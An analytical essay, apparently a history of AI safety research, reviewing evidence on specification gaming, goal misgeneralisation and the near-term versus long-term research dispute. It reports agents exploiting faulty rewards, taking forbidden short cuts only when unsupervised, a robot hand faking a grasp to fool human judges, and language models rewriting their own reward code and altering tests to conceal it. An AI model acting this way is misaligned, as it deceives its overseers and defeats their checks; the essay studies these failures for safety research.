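- In a version of the boat race, they moved back and forth over one square instead of going round the track.
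- In a garden, they put on a bucket that made every tomato plant look watered.
- In a game with a supervisor, they took a forbidden short cut whenever the supervisor was away.

These results support the first premise less than they might seem to. Leike and colleagues had built the loopholes themselves, and they expected the failures because neither algorithm could take the hidden score into account. They acknowledged that this could seem unfair to the agents. But the games do isolate the cause of the failures, because the same algorithms learned the visible task well and the grids were so small that little else could have gone wrong.

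The supervisor game also shows that two failures can look alike but have different causes. The agent lost 30 points for taking the short cut only if the supervisor was present. Leike and colleagues compared this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, and to Bostrom's treacherous turn. But the supervisor was present at random, the agent could see whether it was there, and the agent learned a different route for each case. It had no hidden aim and was not waiting until it became strong enough to resist. A superintelligence that behaved well only under observation might do so for different reasons.

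Leike and colleagues supported the second premise with an argument similar to Steinhardt's. An agent that keeps walking into lava loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, but an agent that benefits from a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it. If this is right, better learning should fix many robustness problems but leave specification problems in place. The experiments didn't test this, because they compared two kinds of algorithm rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same one.

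Their best evidence for the third premise comes from the off switch. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted in 2016 that algorithms of Rainbow's type would be indifferent to interruptions. Rainbow values a situation by the best moves available from there, even if an interruption will prevent it from making them, so the risk of interruption does not steer it away from the direct route. A theoretical remedy had worked in a trained network, with a small change to the code.

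The same feature caused trouble in another game, where a flask of whisky is worth 5 points and a gold coin is worth 50. An agent that drinks the whisky makes most of its later moves at random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated its later score as if it would make the best possible moves, rather than the random ones it would actually make. With a different learning rule, called Sarsa, it accounted for the random moves and left the whisky alone. But Sarsa can make another safety problem worse, because algorithms that use it can learn to resist interruption unless someone modifies them.

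Researchers still use the games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a version for language models, which receive the grid as text and learn which moves they can make, but not what the designers want.

### Krakovna's list

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the Gridworlds, combined several collections of specification gaming into one list of 30 examples. The list covered reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and alter their most successful candidates. She invited anyone to submit more, but accepted only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor. In a 2019 retrospective she counted 20 additions and estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the project. By 2020 the list had around 60 examples.

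Krakovna found that people who heard a single example usually explained how to close that loophole. They had more trouble believing they would have foreseen all 50 examples.

However, the list can't tell us how often specification gaming happens. That rate would be

number of systems that game their objective ÷ number of systems trained.

The list of 60 cases doesn't show how common gaming was, because nobody knows how many systems researchers had trained. Sixty cases would be 6 per cent of 1,000 systems but only 0.006 per cent of a million. The list is also incomplete, since people can't submit cases they never noticed and may not bother with dull ones. It grew as people kept sending in examples, which doesn't show that gaming was becoming more common.

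Krakovna's list proves that gaming occurs in many kinds of system with different designers. This is good evidence that the problem isn't just a few careless people, which supports the first premise. But the examples all fit one description because Krakovna accepted only cases in which a system had met its stated objective in an unintended way, and they may still differ in the causes that would matter in a stronger system. The list also doesn't help with the second premise, because it doesn't compare systems by capability, or with the third, because it doesn't cover remedies.

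In 2019 Krakovna also distinguished mistakes in designing a reward, as in the boat race, from mistakes in implementing it, as when an agent playing Qbert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. But she knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the channel that delivered its reward, probably because existing agents had too few possible actions. That kind of tampering is much closer to what people feared from superintelligence.

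The DeepMind analysis that Krakovna and her colleagues published in 2020 included a more worrying example. Researchers had trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a person's judgements of whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Replacing a written reward with human judgement had not removed the problem, though they noted that more feedback could correct attempts to exploit a reward learned this way. This gives the third premise some support, provided that people can spot the trick.

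Krakovna and colleagues also argued that bugs in simulators matter for real-world systems. The designers of a system for managing road traffic might assume, perhaps without realising it, that the traffic software has no security holes, and a sufficiently clever system might find one. It might also learn to nudge drivers towards easy-to-reach destinations instead of helping them get where they wanted to go. These possibilities illustrate why gaming might get worse as systems become more capable, but the researchers had no measurements showing that it does.

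Krakovna later said in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* that the evidence for specification gaming was strong, with more than 70 examples by then, as well as cases of people gaming rules. She thought it was often a judgement call whether a language model had gamed its task or just failed at it. She found the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weaker.

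Her main worry was that misaligned systems would seek power, and she called the evidence for this quite uncertain. She didn't think existing systems pursued goals consistently enough to demonstrate it. Although she had compiled the list of examples, she estimated that her view of AI risk rested about 60 per cent on conceptual arguments and only 40 per cent on examples. An agent that circles for points and a machine that takes over a power station to protect its reward may both have badly chosen objectives, but the second also needs long-term plans and the ability to carry them out.

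### Remedies that stop working

Critch and Krueger warned of a false sense of security because a fix for weak systems may not work on strong ones, even if both fail for the same reason. They still thought solving present safety problems could help prevent an existential catastrophe, and they wanted researchers to study which solutions would also work on much more capable systems.

One of the remedies in *Concrete Problems* shows how this could happen. Designers can set a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and stop the agent if it does. In the office this might be a switch that seems to set the count of messes to zero. A weaker agent would press the switch and get caught. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do something less obvious. Engineers who had seen the trip wire catch many weaker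 agents might conclude that the more capable one was safe.

How much harm this does depends on what people would have done without the remedy. Suppose a powerful system will cause a disaster unless the remedy works on it, and the remedy has an 80 per cent chance of working. If the company was going to release the system anyway, the remedy cuts the chance of disaster from 100 to 20 per cent. If it would otherwise have held the system back, the remedy raises the chance from zero to 20 per cent.

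In 2016, researchers at MIRI proposed a way to identify such remedies. They regarded a remedy as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. The trip wire fails this test. Rainbow's indifference to interruption does better, since it doesn't depend on keeping the button secret. The test is useful because people can apply it before a powerful system exists, but it catches only weaknesses they can foresee.

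### Feedback, recruits and credibility

Studying present failures might be worthwhile even if the third premise is false and none of the remedies lasts. One benefit is that researchers can find out quickly when an idea is bad, which is harder when theorising about superintelligence. For example, Amodei and colleagues suggested testing methods for avoiding side effects in a toy world full of vases, with a new layout each time so that the agent couldn't memorise it.

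The feedback is more useful when a method fails. Leike and colleagues argued that if an algorithm behaves unsafely in a very simple world, it is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. They also warned that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one. A failure can still mislead, however, if the method needs a more capable system. Telling Rainbow in plain English not to get the box stuck would have been useless because it couldn't process language, but the same instruction might work with a language model.

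Studying present failures also attracts researchers and gives the field credibility. A machine learning student could work on the five problems with familiar tools and publish the results without first accepting Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. Krakovna used her list to persuade people that safety problems were difficult and needed general solutions. She was surprised by how widely others used it, and thought it was popular partly because it was fun to read.

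But some of this credibility came from leaving out superintelligence. Many researchers care about present failures because those failures already harm people, and they have no particular reason to ask whether a remedy would work on a much stronger system. A field that grows by recruiting them may get very good at preventing accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase, and still not know how to control a system that can recognise a trip wire set to detect its misbehaviour.

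## 2016 to 2025: the dispute between near-term and long-term research

From 2016, some researchers who worked on present AI failures complained that talk of superintelligence was drawing attention away from people AI was already harming. Others replied that the two kinds of research didn't have to compete.

### Harm now and lessons for later

A present-day AI problem may deserve study because it harms people now, or because it is a proxy problem, meaning that its cause might also operate in more capable systems. Problems often meet only one of these criteria.

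| | May teach us about stronger systems | Probably teaches us little about them |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms people now** | A chatbot that learns to manipulate its users | A hiring tool that copies past discrimination |
| **Harms nobody** | A boat-race agent that circles for points | A game program that crashes when its memory is full |

Unlike the boat-race agent, which hurt nobody, the hiring tool does harm now. Suppose managers used to hire 30 of every 100 qualified men who applied and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. A tool that learns to predict their decisions will rate a woman's chances at half a man's, and making its predictions more accurate won't help, because the discrimination is in the records it learns from. The women it rejects need a remedy now, but that remedy might be a law or better records, and neither would do much to control a superintelligence.

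This placement is debatable. If the company wanted good workers, its managers' past decisions were a proxy for that objective, and the hiring tool resembles the boat in pursuing a proxy. Whether a problem belongs in the left-hand column depends on its cause and on whether its remedy would still work on a stronger system.

People on both sides of the dispute have reasons to study manipulative chatbots. Häggström argued in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that a dangerous AI could act on the world without robots by manipulating people. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues opposed making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority in a 2023 article for the magazine *Noema*, but they also wanted research on detecting manipulation that engineers never intended.

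The failure of Google's photo software, which labelled people of colour as gorillas, is harder to classify as near-term or long-term. In the 2016 conversation that Conn introduced, Amodei said the software should have detected that its input was unfamiliar and been more cautious. A stronger system would need the same caution. But if Leike and colleagues are right that better learning fixes many such failures, the problem may shrink as systems improve.

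### The charge of distraction

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", as Baum (2016) reported. Such criticism increased in 2023, after the Statement on AI Risk. In an editorial, Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

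Richards and colleagues argued that if extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers will get less attention. Their reasons were that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. They thought extinction by a superintelligence was possible but very unlikely, and they didn't want research on it to stop.

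They also argued that the two concerns can call for opposite laws. Stopping companies from publishing their models might make it harder for a rogue system to spread, but it might also hinder efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies. Lawmakers would face this conflict even if they had unlimited time.

Another complaint is about whose suffering counts. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article partly about AI in the global South, one author accuses wealthy people in the North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

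In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) had already considered what near-term and long-term research might be competing for. She thought media coverage of superintelligence had done so much harm that she would be happy to see it stop. But she saw little competition for money, because donors such as Open Philanthropy were unlikely to fund work that had no bearing on advanced AI. She also thought long-term safety research was too small a field to drain talent from elsewhere, and that someone who cares mainly about social justice would probably choose to work on algorithmic bias anyway.

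This answer was good in 2018, but it has weakened as the field has grown and AI companies have begun hiring safety researchers. It also leaves out lawmakers' time, which was central to the later complaint.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Richards and colleagues had anticipated this question with their point that attention is finite. However, total attention to AI can grow by drawing attention from other subjects. Suppose present harms get 80 units of attention and extinction gets 20. If extinction gains 20 and the total stays at 100, present harms fall to 60. If publicity about extinction raises the total to 130, present harms rise to 90. Häggström, who says that his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, made this point without the numbers and concluded that only evidence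 could settle the question.

The evidence from 2023 is mixed but mostly goes against the charge. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The summit's organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and job losses.

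Häggström thought that AI ethics had gained attention and resources overall that year, though other causes, most obviously ChatGPT, might explain this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, which then led people to worry about extinction, rather than the worry causing the investment.

Some critics suspect that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation of what they already sell. Executives who ask to regulate themselves could distract lawmakers, but this doesn't make extinction less likely. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommended evaluating a risk separately from its politics.

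### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten them from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing or, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

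The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Bold figures remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| What participants rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
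| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

Only the 0.42-point fall in May supports the distraction charge. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and there was no such fall in the larger June study. The experiments therefore make a large drop in concern about present harms unlikely, though they can't rule out a small one. Participants in June also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

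But participants could give both dangers the top score, so these ratings didn't require them to choose. A parliament with time for only one AI law does have to choose. A newspaper may also have to drop a story about biased hiring to print one about extinction, and its readers then can't react to the dropped story. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle questions about funding and regulation.

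People who want the public to act on extinction risk may do better by talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work.

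### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society, since presentists and futurists could both belong to the second group.

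Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also considered the divide a mistake. They advised people worried about the distant future to pay attention to current policies and collaborations, which could affect how advanced AI turns out. People working on present problems could use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels caused confusion. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate things: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far ahead its effects lie (impacts), how well anyone understands them (certainty) and how large they are (extremity). Each is a matter of degree, and research can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another.

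| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | Permanent tyranny using present-day surveillance | Superintelligence with a faulty goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing | Existing | Far more advanced |
| Impacts | Immediate | Lasting far into the future | Lasting far into the future |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood | Speculative | Speculative |
| Extremity | Limited | Extreme | Extreme |

People can easily overlook the tyranny in the middle column if they sort everything into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research near this area. They study the lasting effects of present and fairly near-future AI because others had neglected the subject.

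They also thought the labels led people to argue past each other. Etzioni used his survey to show that superintelligence was not imminent, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its being imminent. They thought the two men disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Other disagreements are moral. Someone who thinks we should help the worst-off first may choose to work on unfair algorithms however certain the danger from superintelligence is.

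Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions make it easier to say what a project is about, but a proxy problem is hard to place on the first one, because someone who studies the boat-race agent works on an existing system to learn about a much more advanced one.

In *Near-term motivation for AGI alignment*, Krakovna (2023) questioned whether alignment was a long-term concern. People usually justify alignment research by humanity's long-term potential, but she argued that if general AI might arrive within a few decades, it threatens people who are already alive. Häggström similarly wanted to abandon the term "long-term", because by 2024 many forecasts of when general AI would arrive had shrunk from decades to years.

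Krakovna's argument also helps answer Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of hell is worth avoiding because hell is infinitely bad. Richards and colleagues objected that the same reasoning would put extinction ahead of every lesser danger, however unlikely extinction was. But the case for alignment doesn't depend on an infinite loss. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, the expected loss is about 30 million lives, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. That is enough to justify a good deal of research if it might help. Richards and colleagues could still reply that nobody knows whether 0.38 per cent is anywhere near correct.

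The two sides can sometimes agree on a policy without settling their dispute. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Richards and colleagues gave an example, saying that everyone could probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

### Present AI and other existential risks

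Present AI might also contribute to an existential catastrophe without any superintelligence. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) took up Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

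They described several ways in which AI could act as a risk factor. Countries that see AI as a race may cooperate less, take fewer precautions and become more likely to fight. Large technology companies can resist governments that try to regulate them, as Facebook did when it restricted Australian news outlets in 2021 during a dispute over paying for news. AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, and disinformation could make it harder to respond to any danger.

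This is a reason to work on present AI even if we learn nothing about superintelligence from it. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described possible causes without measuring their effects. We can roughly gauge the size of those effects from the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose experts thought AI more than five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. Even if present AI doubled the nuclear risk, the increase would be less than a fifth of the risk they expected from AI. This comparison leaves out permanent tyranny, which might be a more likely result of better surveillance than extinction.

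### "AI Safety for Everyone"

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that people had come to see AI safety as mainly about extinction. They worried that this view would put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers to show how broad the field already was.

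They searched the academic indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, summaries or keywords. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They removed any that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left about one in seven.

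Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or distorted images. Another large group dealt with the difficulty of monitoring systems. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included work on corrigibility and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Most of the research developed and tested practical methods, and only about a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs.

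The search terms probably influenced this result. Engineers commonly call a method "robust" if it copes with bad data, so a search for that word will turn up many papers about noise. The review also left out most work that was not peer-reviewed, including online forum discussions and much of the research from AI companies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged these omissions, which matter because people worried about superintelligence often publish in those places.

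The review therefore shows that plenty of published safety research has little to do with extinction, but it can't establish what share of the whole field such research makes up. It also didn't test whether talk of extinction discourages researchers or makes people resist safety measures, and those claims are a large part of the case for describing the field more broadly.

We also can't tell from the review how many researchers study specification gaming, because it has no separate category for it. Papers on faulty rewards come under "unsafe exploration", while those on agents that tamper with their rewards appear in two other groups. But broadening a field can be worthwhile for present safety alone. For example, a method that helps a car recognise a dirty road sign prevents accidents even if we learn nothing about superintelligence from it.

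## 2021 to 2024: measuring whether specification gaming worsens with capability

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems improved, but nobody had measured whether it did. The case for studying present failures depends partly on the answer, because its second premise is that the cause of those failures persists or gets worse in more capable systems. Between 2021 and 2024 four teams published experiments that help test the argument, though only two of the teams compared weaker systems with stronger ones.

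Gaming can become more frequent, become more harmful or spread to new tasks, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. If a company builds better cleaning robots, more of them may learn to cover their cameras. The number that do so might stay the same while each does more harm, for example because it is now in charge of watching for fires. Or a robot that learned to cover its camera in one office might start tampering with other sensors elsewhere.

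### Stronger agents with the same faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on deliberately faulty rewards, then scored them on a "true" reward that stood for what the designers wanted. They used simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and diabetes treatment, along with the Atari game Riverraid. Each had its own true reward and one or more faulty versions of it.

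They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in an agent's neural network. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did larger agents do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
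| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

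For example, agents rewarded for average speed changed their behaviour suddenly as their size increased. The agents controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller agents let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents kept them stopped on the slip road.

Some invented figures show why this scores well. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 80 km/h. If it doesn't, the nine travel at 100 km/h and the tenth at zero, so the average speed is 90 km/h. But the average journey takes longer. Over 8 km, each trip takes 6 minutes if the car merges. If it is stuck for an hour, the other nine trips take 4.8 minutes, but the average for all ten rises to more than 10 minutes.

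Pan and colleagues called these sudden changes "phase transitions", the physicists' term for events such as water freezing. They make it hard to predict the behaviour of large systems by testing small ones. The team also tried to detect problematic agents without using the true reward. They compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent in the same situations and treated big differences as suspicious. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best result on any task was 88.9 per cent, but every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

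Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. Traffic agents that could control their acceleration more precisely scored about the same on the faulty reward but lower on the true one. When the reward in Riverraid gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger agents didn't do worse, but agents that trained for longer eventually did. A fault in the reward that looks harmless as one kind of capability grows may therefore cause trouble as another grows.

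Most of the faulty rewards were reasonable proxies that rose and fell with the true reward, yet larger agents could still do badly. Checking that a proxy usually agrees with the real goal therefore does not show that the proxy is safe to maximise.

This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, and it concerns harm, measured as lost true reward. It is weak evidence of how often gaming occurs, because the researchers chose the nine faults themselves, so five out of nine is not a rate of gaming.

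Judging how bad the harm was also requires accepting the researchers' choice of true rewards. Two of the simulations show this, and neither looks much like a machine turning against its designers. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. Whether a patient would call that a failure might depend on how much money they have. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The researchers counted this as worse because people might resent rules before they could see many sick patients.

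In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting did no harm because agents that flew better survived longer and collected more points. A faulty reward causes trouble only if the best way to earn it conflicts with the real goal.

The experiment also kept each reward fixed while the agents improved. Developers can improve the reward too, and it matters a great deal whether they can do so fast enough to keep up with the agents.

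### When a better score means a worse answer

Developers often train chatbots using a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing a chatbot more and more strongly for a high score from such a model.

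Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as the imperfect proxies.

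The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers means searching harder for a high score. It also moves the typical answer further from what the chatbot would have written anyway. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the best of n answers it is

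KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of this number, Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d(a − bd).

The constant a sets how quickly answers improve at the start, and b sets how quickly the gains disappear. Both depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
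| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is 4. Zero stands for the average quality of the original chatbot's answers, so with these constants, picking the top-scoring answer out of 24 million would be no better than taking the chatbot's first answer. The tests stopped well short of 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it also predicted results for up to 60,000 well.

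Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose each score is the answer's true reward plus random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then have a true reward about 2 points above average. Half the apparent gain is error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so the true reward should keep rising.

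The curve turns downward only if the proxy stops working at the extremes. For example, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model learns to give long answers high scores. A more intensive search then finds answers much longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps or makes the answer worse. Gao and colleagues thought this kind of failure mainly caused the decline.

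They also trained chatbots by reinforcement learning and found a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d in the formula. Penalizing movement away from the original chatbot, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on the details of their set-up.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Searching harder against a fixed reward model eventually made answers worse, which supports it. But a chatbot with 6 billion parameters did not game the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their best true reward at nearly the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to overshoot sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence against the premise, but it is a reason to distinguish the effects of a bigger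 model from those of a harder search.

Larger reward models also held up better. The constant b fell smoothly as they grew, so a developer who enlarges the reward model along with the chatbot might keep the problem under control. More data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons, but it may not help much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the peak rises roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to this, increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

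Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so in this respect the weaker systems were worse.

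Because the gold reward model's scores were correct by definition, it leaves out the danger of people being fooled, as they were by the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. That danger matters more in practice. Gao and colleagues added that their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They wrote that the formula may no longer hold if later systems can do that, so it shouldn't be used to predict how such systems will behave.

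### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which better rewards would not have helped. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places.

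The agent still dodged everything in its way, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level. This is goal misgeneralisation, the same failure as that of the robot that scrubbed blue carpet. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments were the first to demonstrate it.

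In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers might have wanted either.

The team also tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of every training level. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 runs where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it isn't obvious that the agent had a single goal.

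More varied training mostly fixed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The method in *CoinRun* (2023) keeps the usual training levels but lets the agent continue learning in the new levels, without reward feedback.

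These remedies work if somebody has already noticed which two goals training fails to separate. This is easy with a coin and a wall, but it would be much harder for a system that does many kinds of work for many people.

The experiment is relevant only to the first premise, that present failures share a cause with the feared ones, and it complicates that premise. Langosco and colleagues treat their agent's failure as a different problem from a faulty reward. If a future system failed in this way, research on faulty rewards might not have prepared anyone for it.

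They argued that an agent must learn robust skills before it can misgeneralise a goal, because one that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail in a new level. That is a reason to expect more of these failures from competent systems, but they did not compare weaker and stronger agents, so they did not test the second premise.

### From flattery to tampering

In 2019, Krakovna knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the channel that delivered its reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid et al., 2024) tested whether language models might progress from milder specification gaming to controlling that channel.

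Researchers at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, a model earned reward for agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then tested the model on a task it had not been trained on, in which it had access to the code that calculated its own reward. Any tampering with that code had to carry over from what the model had learned in the earlier tasks.

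After the full series, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent. In 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the change. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. At the same rate it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is evidence that gaming can spread to new and more serious tasks. It supports the first premise, because flattering a user and rewriting a reward seem to have enough in common for training on one to encourage the other. It does not test the second, because the researchers didn't compare weaker models with stronger ones. The tampering was also rare, and it followed training designed to reward gaming at every step. A company trying to prevent gaming would not deliberately train a model that way, though it might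 accidentally reward some flattery.

Denison and colleagues also tested a remedy by retraining models not to game the early tasks. This reduced tampering in the last task but didn't eliminate it, and a developer who checked only for flattery would have thought the problem was solved. The result only partly supports the third premise, that a fix for mild failures will also prevent serious ones.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, report that reward hacking learned on other tasks also carries over to new ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports this too, but finds that it happens less often when the tasks are harder.

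### Hadshar's verdict

In October 2023, before the tampering experiment, Hadshar of AI Impacts published *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which assessed the case that a misaligned system might seek power and permanently take control from people. Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

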